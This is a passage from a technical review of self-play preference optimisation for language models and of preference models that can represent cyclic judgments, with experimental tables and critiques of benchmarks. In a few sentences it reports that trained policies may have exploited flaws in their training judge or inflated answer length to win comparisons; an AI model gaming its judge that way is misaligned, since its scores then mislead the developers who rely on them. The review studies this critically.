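No published training run appears to show a language model following a cycle in its judge's preferences. The closest evidence comes from the circling robot and simulations with a handful of responses. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 iterations, far more than in most such experiments. Without a penalty toward a reference policy, its answers quickly grew longer and it fell behind models trained by other methods. The researchers attributed this to instability and didn't report a return to earlier behaviour.

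Not observing cycling in training runs is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Most runs may be too short to complete a loop, and a KL penalty damps the motion. Judges also produce few preference cycles, and many of those may be noise or lie below a Condorcet winner. The usual measurements could also miss a loop. Each prompt has its own set of responses, so the policy could be at different points of its loop on different prompts, and its average win rate against a fixed opponent could stay flat.

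A direct test for cycling would be to save models throughout training and compare their answers prompt by prompt. If a later model beats a middle one and the middle one beats an early one, but the early one reliably beats the later one on the same prompt, training has followed a cycle. Repeating the comparisons in both orders would help rule out noise and position bias. If the policy keeps circling, its answers should also resemble earlier ones again as training continues.

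## Self-play methods for language models and their results

The convergence theorems assume an algorithm that updates the probability of every response at once, which is impossible for a language model. Practical methods turn each update into a loss that developers can estimate from a few sampled responses and the judge's verdicts on them. Models trained this way have often scored higher than models trained with DPO or a reward model. But in most of these experiments the judge ranked responses by a single number, so its preferences could not form a cycle.

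### Turning the equilibrium into a loss

Munos and colleagues turn Nash-MD into a policy-gradient method, Nash-MD-PG. For each prompt, the policy writes a response y, an opponent writes y′, and the judge gives the probability that y is better. The policy's parameters then move in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The update makes y more likely if its margin above one half exceeds the penalty. Subtracting one half doesn't change the average update, but it reduces the noise.

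Nash-MD-PG trains the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, which combines their log-probabilities with weights 1 − β and β. Setting β to 0 gives self-play, and setting it to 1 trains the policy against the starting model. Computing the mixture exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Nash-MD-PG mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time. It also takes a single gradient step where Nash-MD solves each round's problem exactly, and it treats β as a free setting, although the theory fixes it at ητ.

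Other methods treat each round as a regression. Taking logarithms of the self-play update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where Z is again a sum over all possible responses. SPPO, a 2024 method whose full name is also Self-Play Preference Optimization, replaces log Z with η/2. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), who set several of these losses side by side in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, give its regression target as η times the estimated win rate minus one half. The replacement works well for small steps, because the policy's average win rate against itself is one half. In the running example, with a uniform policy and η = 1, log Z is 0.501. To estimate the win rates, developers sample several responses and have the judge compare them with each other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

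Zhang and colleagues avoid both Z and the win-rate estimates in Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO). Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another cancels Z. The policy writes two responses, the judge picks a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and training minimises the square of

log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ητ · log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − (1 − ητ) · log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)) − η/2.

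The target is η/2 for every pair. This works because a response with a high win rate appears more often as the winner, so averaging over many pairs recovers the win rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimiser is exactly the mirror-descent update with a KL penalty, provided both responses come from the current policy.

If ητ = 1, the current policy drops out of the formula and the target becomes 1/(2τ). This gives the loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains on a fixed set of comparisons. In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues proposed an online version that samples new pairs from the current policy, and proved that the equilibrium minimises this version's loss.

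In each round, INPO and SPPO both fit one number per response, its average win rate, much as a reward model does. In the running example, A has the highest average win rate against a uniform policy, so a first round starting from that policy raises A's probability relative to C's, even though the judge prefers C to A. The cycle affects training only in later rounds, when the methods compute new win rates against the changed policy.

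Most of the experiments ran for only three rounds, with very large steps. In the notation used here, Zhang and colleagues chose η = 200 and τ of about 0.0017. If each round reached its exact solution, a policy that started out uniform in the running example would almost always answer A after the first round and almost always C after the second. Their convergence theorem guarantees little for so short a run, because with this τ its bound on the divergence from equilibrium after three rounds is about 2.9 million at best. A network trained with small gradient steps may stop well short of the exact solutions, which would limit the jumps, but then the theorem would no longer apply.

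### Direct Nash Optimization in theory and practice

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the same update but use a logistic loss. In the ideal version of their method (DNO), each pair's label is a probability computed from the difference between the two responses' win rates against the current policy. They prove that each exact round produces a policy that the judge prefers to the previous one, which they call monotonic improvement. This guarantee doesn't rule out circling, because a policy that moves from A to C, then to B, then back to A beats its predecessor every time.

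In the simpler, practical version, the policy writes five responses to each prompt and GPT-4-Turbo adds a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then scores all six together on a six-point scale. Only a response that scores 5 or 6 can be the winner in a training pair, and the loser must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the policy wrote the winner. The pairs then go into the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference. Rosset and colleagues say this can be described as an iterative version of DPO.

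DNO trained a 7-billion-parameter model for six rounds on about 600,000 prompts, raising its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 33.1%. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the benchmark, supplied example answers and scored the training data, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

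### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a pairwise judge and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. They then trained each policy for 10,000 steps, starting from the same fine-tuned model. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the policies' summaries, with 2,000 samples for each pair of policies.

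| Weight on the starting model in the opponent (β) | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the reward-model policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Mixtures of 0.125 to 0.375 did best, and the policy with β = 0.125 beat all the others. The drop at 0.25 is larger than the sampling error of about 2.3 points, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. Munos and colleagues decline to claim that their approach is better. The two approaches learned from different judges, and they did not tune the settings heavily.

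The policy trained only against the starting model beat that model less often than any other policy did, although beating it was its only objective. Munos and colleagues suggest that it exploited flaws in the training judge. But the policy also did worse than self-play on its own training objective. Under the training judge, its payoff against the starting model, after the KL penalty, was 0.933, compared with 0.981 for self-play. Overfitting to the judge therefore can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that a policy that already wins most comparisons against a weak opponent learns little from winning another. An opponent that improves keeps the comparisons informative, which would help even if the judge had no cycles.

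The results also show little sign of cycles between policies. The only cycles involve four policies whose win rates against each other all lie between 48.8% and 51.2%, which is within sampling error of 50%. But these rates are averages over many posts, so they could hide cycles among the summaries of a single post.

### INPO with and without a cycle-free judge

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and compared INPO with SPPO and iterative DPO. They ran INPO and iterative DPO with two judges, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 16.0%.

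| Method | Reward model as judge | Pairwise model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | not run | 32.8% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

A reward model can't produce cyclic preferences, yet INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points when a reward model was the judge. With the same judge, it led by 10.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems. Most of INPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on cyclic preferences.

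Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.0 points for INPO but only 0.2 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard the pattern reversed, with gains of 5.4 points for iterative DPO and 3.1 for INPO. The pairwise judge was more accurate on a standard benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it produced cycles, so the larger gain for INPO in the first comparison may not mean that INPO makes better use of cycles.

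Tuning may explain part of INPO's lead. Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO but took iterative DPO's implementation from earlier work. When they started from a Llama 3 model that had already gone through preference training, INPO's AlpacaEval lead over iterative DPO with the pairwise judge shrank from 14.1 points to 6.4.

The practical version of INPO also departs from its proof, which assumes two random responses and a winner drawn according to the judge's probabilities. It has the policy generate eight responses, then uses a knockout tournament of ten comparisons to select the best and the worst. Training uses the pair only if the best beats the worst in an eleventh comparison.

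### Newer methods

Wu and colleagues extend INPO by replacing its single previous policy with a weighted set of past policies. They describe these past policies as opponents in a multiplayer game, but the current policy writes the responses that the judge compares. The loss uses the past policies' log-probabilities to keep the new policy close to several earlier versions of itself.

The multiplayer experiments trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds with a reward model as judge, and used GPT-5-mini to judge the benchmarks. The multiplayer method scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.1% for INPO, 56.0% for SPPO and 54.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 52.3%, against 48.0% for INPO and 45.6% for DPO. Its 1.2-point lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is smaller than the standard error of a simple win rate on 805 prompts, which is about 1.7 points. A variant that gives each player its own reward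 model reached 59.6% on AlpacaEval, but its players pursue different objectives and it has no convergence guarantee.

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness of INPO, which is that it learns only from responses its policy already tends to generate. If a rare response would beat the policy, training may never sample it and so never correct the problem. They prove that in the worst case, the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/τ.

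Nan and colleagues' method, Direct Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (DENPO), trains a second policy to find opponents that expose poorly explored comparisons, and adds a term that keeps the main policy close to its recent responses. They compared DENPO with INPO and with XPO, an exploratory form of DPO. All three methods used the same prompts and the same reward model as judge. The table gives averages over three training runs.

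| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, eight times the step | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, eight times the step | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO. It did better only with larger steps, which it tolerated but which made INPO worse than the starting model. The runs with larger steps also used a KL penalty a quarter as strong. These results are useful evidence about stability, but they don't show that either method handles cycles well.

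*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For each prompt, the model generates eight images, and five scoring models rank them. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and loser. On one set of test prompts, the Nash method's images beat those of the original SDXL model 77.7% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. On two other sets, it led by 77.0% to 72.0% and by 77.3% to 75.2%. The same five scoring models provided the training signal and the evaluation, so these gains may overstate any improvement that people would notice.

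### Did the judges have cycles?

The papers on these methods all cite cyclic preferences as a motivation, but in most of their experiments, the way training pairs were chosen ruled out such cycles.

| Experiment | What ordered the responses in training | Could its preferences form a cycle? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munos and colleagues | a pairwise model | yes, at an unreported rate |
| Rosset and colleagues | scores from 1 to 6 by GPT-4-Turbo | no |
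| Zhang and colleagues | a reward model, or a pairwise model | no with the first; yes with the second, at an unreported rate |
| Wu and colleagues | reward models, one per player | no for any one player |
| Nan and colleagues | a reward model | no |
| Hu and colleagues | average rank under five scoring models | no |

In the image experiment, the rankings from the five scoring models could produce cyclic majority preferences. But averaging the ranks gives each image one number, which removes any such cycle before training starts.

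Even the pairwise judges may have been close to Bradley–Terry. In the summarisation experiment, the pairwise judge agreed with people on 78% of test comparisons and the reward model on 76%. This two-point gap makes strong cycles in that data unlikely, and it could also arise because comparing two summaries side by side is easier than scoring each alone. Other researchers have run SPPO with a preference model designed to represent cycles, but the main results above don't depend on one.

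### What else could explain the gains

Training on fresh samples may explain some of the gains from self-play. In a controlled comparison by Rosset and colleagues, three rounds of DNO reached a raw win rate of 25.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while four passes of DPO over a fixed dataset reached 18.2%. DNO's answers were longer, and controlling for length narrowed the gap, with DNO at 22.6% and DPO at 19.5%.

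To test whether the rounds themselves mattered, they also shuffled together every pair that DNO had generated over its three rounds and trained the original model on them in one pass. The length-controlled win rate fell from 22.6% to 18.6%, which suggests that the repeated rounds helped, perhaps because each round trained on responses typical of the current policy. But the one-pass model scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.70 against 7.48. Neither comparison tests the equilibrium, because a single score ordered the responses in all of these runs.

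A moving reference is another candidate. Hu and colleagues kept their sampling and scoring models fixed and varied only how much of the anchor came from the starting model rather than the previous policy. When the whole anchor came from the starting model, which makes the method online DPO, the average score on ImageReward (one of the five scoring models) was 0.69. An even split raised it to 0.89, and smaller shares for the starting model gave lower scores than that.

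An even split also weakens the penalty. If the preference signal stayed constant, repeated rounds with that split would eventually move the log-probabilities twice as far from the starting model as online DPO does. The gain could come from this extra movement alone, rather than from the game-theoretic method. Running online DPO with half the penalty would test this explanation, and a similar control would be useful for INPO, which also anchors partly to the previous policy.

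The benchmarks are also a poor measure of the equilibrium. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, whereas the equilibrium policy at least ties with every opponent. If the fixed opponent in the running example always answered B, a policy that always answered A would win 80% of the time and the equilibrium policy only 50%, so the always-A policy would score higher even though C can beat it.

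The choice of method did matter in COMAL's three-response simulation and SPO's control problem, where researchers knew the preferences were cyclic. But both tests were far simpler than training a language model to write open-ended answers.

To test whether the equilibrium matters, researchers could train a language model with INPO and with iterative DPO, first under a judge with strong, repeatable cycles and then under a reward model fitted to that judge's verdicts. They would use the same prompts, number of samples and number of rounds throughout, and tune both methods equally. They would then train new opponents to beat each finished policy. If the equilibrium matters, INPO's policy should be harder to beat than iterative DPO's under the cyclic judge, and that advantage should shrink under the reward model.

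## Preference models that can represent cycles

To train a policy against cyclic preferences, developers need a preference model that can represent them. Some such models read both responses together, some give each response a vector instead of a score, and some combine a vector with a score. These models can reproduce cycles that researchers construct. On ordinary preference data they are slightly more accurate than Bradley–Terry models, but there is little evidence that cycles explain the difference.

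### Reading both responses together

A pair-input model takes the prompt and both responses as one text. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) built one by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to answer "A" or "B". If the model gives these answers probabilities p_A and p_B, the preference for the first response is p_A/(p_A + p_B). The model scores each pair separately, so its preferences don't have to fit a ranking, and a large enough network could represent any preference function.

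Its verdict can also depend on the order in which the two responses appear. Dong and colleagues randomised the order during training to reduce this position bias, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that such models can remain highly asymmetric. Averaging over both orders restores antisymmetry but doubles the number of calls, which already grows with the square of the number of responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production system for character chatbots, uses a pointwise model to guide reinforcement learning and both pointwise and pairwise models to help evaluate the result.

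Dong and colleagues trained a pair-input model and a Bradley–Terry model from the same starting model on the same data, then compared them on RewardBench, a benchmark of choosing the better of two responses. The pair-input model scored 94.7% on reasoning and the Bradley–Terry model scored 86.4%. Their scores in the other three categories differed by less than two points. Cycles probably don't explain the reasoning gap, because the reasoning items compare correct answers with incorrect ones. Mistakes may be easier to detect when the model processes both answers together.

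### Giving each response a vector

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (GPM) reads one response at a time and returns a vector. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, v = (v₁, v₂), and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

s(y, y′) = v₁v₂′ − v₂v₁′.

Swapping the responses flips the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The preference probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), is therefore antisymmetric without any averaging.

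GPM gives every vector a length of 1, so only its angle θ matters. Writing v as (cos θ, sin θ) gives

s(y, y′) = cos θ · sin θ′ − sin θ · cos θ′ = sin(θ′ − θ).

Each response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all sin 120°, or 0.87. This is a balanced cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time.

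The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the same formula. If vectors can have any length and each response gets v = (r, 1), then s(y, y′) is r − r′, the difference between the two responses' scores.

A sine can't exceed 1, which would limit every preference to 73%. GPM therefore multiplies it by a scale that it computes from the prompt. Even with this scale, unit vectors in one plane can't represent every cycle. In a cycle of three responses, the largest log-odds must be smaller than the sum of the other two. The running example, with log-odds of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, narrowly fails this test.

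Adding planes removes this limit. With k planes, each response gets 2k numbers, and the model sums the log-odds from the planes, each with its own scale. Zhang and colleagues prove that k planes can reproduce any preferences among 2k responses, so two planes are enough for the running example and four for any eight responses. A language model can write far more responses than that, so in practice the number of planes limits how complicated the preferences the model represents can be. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use three planes in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* and say that the best number depends on the training data.

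GPM takes about as much compute as a reward model because the language model processes each response only once, and each comparison then takes a few multiplications. A response's log-odds against a group's average vector equal its average log-odds against the group, so it doesn't have to be compared with each member separately.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

GPM mixes ranking and cycles in the same vectors, but the two can be separated. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) showed how to split pairwise comparisons into score differences and a cyclic remainder.

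Each response's score is its average log-odds against the whole pool, counting a tie with itself. In the running example, A's score is (0 + 1.39 − 0.41)/3 = 0.33, while B gets −0.18 and C gets −0.15. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part:

| Preference | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
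| C over A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

The cyclic part is the same on every link because the score differences around a cycle cancel. The three log-odds sum to 2.64, so the cyclic part of each link is a third of that, or 0.88. It gives no response an overall advantage, since each gains as much against one opponent as it loses against the other.

When every pair has a value, the split is unique and the two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up. In the running example, the cyclic part accounts for 83% of the total squared log-odds. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out that this orthogonality on the log-odds scale doesn't carry over to probabilities.

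Preferences can have a cyclic part even when they don't form a cycle. If the judge preferred A to C 60% of the time, there would be no cycle, but the cyclic part would still be 0.61 per link. The scores also depend on the pool, as Borda scores do, but changing the pool only moves preference between the two parts, which still add up to the judge's exact preferences.

### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

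Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build this split into a preference model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model gives each response a score r and a GPM vector v, and predicts

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic term(v, v′).

One language model produces both the score and the vector, and training fits them together on ordinary pairwise comparisons.

Huang and colleagues argue that GPM has difficulty representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. It can't represent one in a single plane, because all the responses that a vector beats lie in the half-plane on one side of it, and a cycle has to go all the way round the origin. This would matter in training, because such a response is a Condorcet winner, and a preference model that can't represent it could send the policy round the cycle instead.

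Two planes solve the problem, as Huang and colleagues also show, because one can represent the cycle while the other places the winner ahead of all its members. They then claim that, for any fixed number of planes, some cycle can't be represented together with a winner. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors, using the same angles in every plane. Their two-plane construction represents the same cycle with different vectors and can include a winner. A narrower version of the claim holds, because representing a cycle's exact probabilities can require all the planes.

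HRC is a GPM with one extra plane reserved for the score. A GPM with the same total number of planes can therefore represent everything HRC can, so HRC's advantage over it is that HRC learns a ranking more easily.

The trained HRC model doesn't separate the two parts cleanly. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, but Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one model. They acknowledge that the vectors may therefore carry some of the ranking. Subtracting each prompt's average vector after training and adding the lost ranking to the scores would correct this without changing any prediction.

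### Accuracy on constructed and real preferences

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several criteria. They made the cycles by switching the criterion between comparisons, so honesty might decide between A and B, and helpfulness between B and C. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model, which must get at least one comparison in every cycle wrong. However, they trained GPM for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and tested it on different pairs from the same dataset, so the result shows that GPM can store cycles but not that it can predict them on new prompts.

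Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beat the other three. A one-plane GPM failed to learn the cycle, as their theorem predicts. HRC learned the preferences faster than a two-plane GPM and ended up more accurate.

The differences on real preference data are much smaller. All the models in the table below were trained on versions of the same collection of about 80,000 comparisons. The GPM and HRC figures are for the best number of planes on each test, which gives those two models a slight advantage.

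| Test and size of preference model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% | not run |
| RewardBench, 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% | not run |
| RewardBench, 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 2B, Huang and colleagues | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
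| RewardBench 2, 8B, Huang and colleagues | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

When Huang and colleagues retrained the models, GPM's largest lead shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2, mostly because the Bradley–Terry baseline improved.

These benchmarks also can't show whether a model represents cycles well. Every item in RewardBench, and most in RewardBench 2, has one best response, so a model that gives each response a single score could in principle get all of these right. Any real gain on them must therefore come from something other than representing cycles, such as the extra flexibility making the model easier to fit.

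Some of the gain may be chance. On RewardBench 2, each model's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, although part of this error cancels when models are compared on the same items. Huang and colleagues highlight items with several equally good answers, where the 8B HRC model scored 74.5% and both alternatives scored 73.5%. But scores in this category move in steps of about 0.98 points, which implies that it has 102 items and that HRC leads by one. Removing parts of HRC also sometimes helped. An 8B version without the rule that vectors have length 1 scored 71.3%, more than any version of the full model.

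### Training policies against these models

Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B policy by self-play, with either GPM or a Bradley–Terry model as the judge. The policies trained with GPM had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 but wrote longer answers. After correction for length, their win rates were lower in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may score comprehensive answers higher, but it may simply have learned to reward length more.

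Huang and colleagues combine HRC with a new training method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). It uses the SPPO update but changes the judge in each round t:

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · score part + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic part.

They set λ to 1, so the first round doubles the weight of the score part and gives the cyclic part zero weight. By the third and final round, the score part has a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic part 0.42. The average policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the full preferences as the number of rounds grows, but the cyclic part would take 100 rounds to reach 90% of its normal weight.

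The table shows results after three rounds, using preference models of two sizes to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval, 2B judge | AlpacaEval, 8B judge | Arena-Hard, 2B judge | Arena-Hard, 8B judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 33.1% | 33.1% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
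| GPM, SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

HRC with DSPPO came first in all four columns, but the gains with the 8B judge were small. On MT-Bench, that combination scored 7.86, below the starting model's 8.07.

The schedule results give little evidence that cycles help. With the 8B judge, HRC did no better than the Bradley–Terry model on AlpacaEval when the cyclic part kept its full weight throughout. It improved by 1.3 points when DSPPO reduced that weight, and fell to 38.7% when the first round used only the cyclic part. Since DSPPO also increases the weight on the scores, more decisive preferences could explain its gain. Training with a Bradley–Terry model and the same increased weights would test this.

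### Structure or noise in the cyclic part

Noise alone produces a cyclic part, because estimated log-odds around a triple almost never sum to exactly zero. Suppose a judge finds three responses equally good and compares each pair ten times. The estimated cyclic part will typically be about 0.37 per link, although the true value is zero. With 100 comparisons per pair it falls to about 0.12. A flexible preference model can fit this noise, and most preference datasets have far fewer than ten labels per pair.

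A simpler model can therefore predict better even when its assumptions are wrong. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that results from real games don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but that Elo ratings, which give each player a single score, still predict them well. Which method predicted best depended heavily on how sparse the data were.

One safeguard is to add cycles only when the data clearly support them. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) builds the cyclic part from elementary cycles and looks for the smallest set that explains the comparisons. GPM and HRC limit the complexity of the cyclic part through their number of planes, but they don't test whether it is real.

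A better test would train HRC and a Bradley–Terry model on some prompts, then evaluate both on new prompts where the judge's cycles persist across repeated comparisons. If HRC has learned real structure, it should predict all three preferences in those cycles more often than chance. If it has mostly fitted noise, its advantage over Bradley–Terry should disappear.

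## Judging on several criteria: a source of cycles and a way to train with them

A preference model can represent a cycle without showing what caused it. One possible cause is that the judge weighs several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and combines them in a way that no single score can reproduce. Judging each criterion separately avoids some of these cycles, but the training method then has to resolve conflicts between the criteria.

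### How a consistent judge becomes cyclic

Suppose a judge ranks three responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The judge ranks the three responses consistently on each criterion. But if it prefers whichever response wins on more criteria, it prefers A to B (on accuracy and brevity), B to C (on accuracy and clarity) and C to A (on clarity and brevity). Their total scores across the criteria are tied.

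The criteria play the same role as Condorcet's three voters, but they can produce a stronger cycle. A judge that always picks the option that wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time, so its links add up to 3, above the limit of 2 for consistent voters. This rule could explain a cycle as strong as the one in the running example.

Cycles are impossible if the judge scores each response on its own and combines the scores with the same weights in every comparison on a given prompt. Each response then has one total, and the response with the higher total wins. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity, the totals are 2.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.7 for C. The weights can differ between prompts, because a cycle only involves responses to the same prompt.

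Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, worked out how far a judge can depart from this rule. In Tversky's model, the judge takes the difference d between two options on each criterion, applies a function φ to it, and prefers the first option if

φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … + φₙ(dₙ) > 0.

Each φ is continuous and increasing, and reversing the sign of d reverses the sign of φ(d). Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, preferences over all possible options are transitive only if every φ is linear, which amounts to giving each criterion a fixed weight. With two criteria, preferences are transitive if the two functions are the same after rescaling d. When these conditions fail, some set of three responses forms a cycle, though any particular set may not.

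Counting criteria is an extreme departure from linearity, because a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of two. Giving large leads extra weight can also produce a cycle. If the judge decides each pair on the criterion where the two responses differ most, B beats A on clarity, C beats B on brevity and A beats C on accuracy, which is the same cycle in reverse.

Some training systems use weights that change with the pair. The *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list the main differences between two responses, then write criteria and weights for that pair. The model scores each criterion from −2 to 2, and the system takes the weighted average. This lets the judge focus on what separates the two responses, but it may use different criteria to compare A with B than to compare B with C, so cycles are possible. During training, the system compares each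 response with a single reference response from the same group. This gives every response one number, which depends on the choice of reference.

Thresholds can produce a cycle with only two criteria. The following scores are based on an example of Tversky's about job applicants:

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The judge gives accuracy priority but ignores accuracy differences of one point or less, because they may be measurement error. A therefore beats B and B beats C on clarity, but C beats A on accuracy.

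A threshold could cause a problem in training, where the judge compares responses from the same policy, which tend to be similar. If every difference in accuracy is below the threshold, clarity decides every comparison. The policy could then move from C to B to A, losing a little accuracy each time, even though the judge would prefer C to A if it compared them directly. This follows from the rule, but the studies discussed here don't test it in a language model.

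### Evidence from people

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that people who choose on several criteria should sometimes have cyclic preferences. May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The candidates differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and their rankings on these criteria followed the pattern in the first table. The students saw the pairs at different times and couldn't declare a tie.

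Seventeen students, or 27%, had cyclic preferences. Choosing by coin toss would have produced almost as many cycles, about 15 or 16, but roughly half would have run in each direction. All 17 of the students' cycles ran in the direction predicted by counting criteria.

Tversky tested the threshold rule with five gambles. From the first to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky expected them to choose the larger prize when the two chances were close, and the better chance when they were far apart.

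Of 18 students who took a preliminary test, eight showed signs of this pattern and went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times. Six of the eight had cyclic majority preferences, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected transitivity for five of them. One student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 gamble 70% of the time and the $4.50 over the $4.00 60% of the time, but the $4.00 over the $5.00 85% of the time.

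In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and spaced the applicants' scores to suit each student's apparent threshold. Of the triples, 30.7% were cyclic, compared with 19.9% expected under the best-fitting transitive preferences and 30.2% under the threshold rule.

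These experiments show that cycles can be produced on purpose, but they don't show that cycles are common. Tversky selected participants who were likely to have them, and the results also depended on the spacing of the options. Among 36 other students in a single session, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did with larger differences in probability.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) cites a reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne that found only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity to be statistically significant. *Risky decision making* lists three later studies that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

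Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that the person ever had cyclic preferences. In their example, an academic adviser always chooses the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day. The adviser's ranking is consistent on any given day, but the choices over many weeks reproduce Condorcet's paradox. The student with the gambles could be a similar case. A mixture of consistent rankings can't produce a sum above 2 for the three links, and the student's sum is 2.15, but its sampling error is about 0.17.

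Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 sets of choices pooled across people, including May's. Only four departed significantly from what a mixture of consistent rankings could produce, which is about the number expected by chance. But their test uses only the share of choices for each pair, so it could miss individuals with cyclic preferences.

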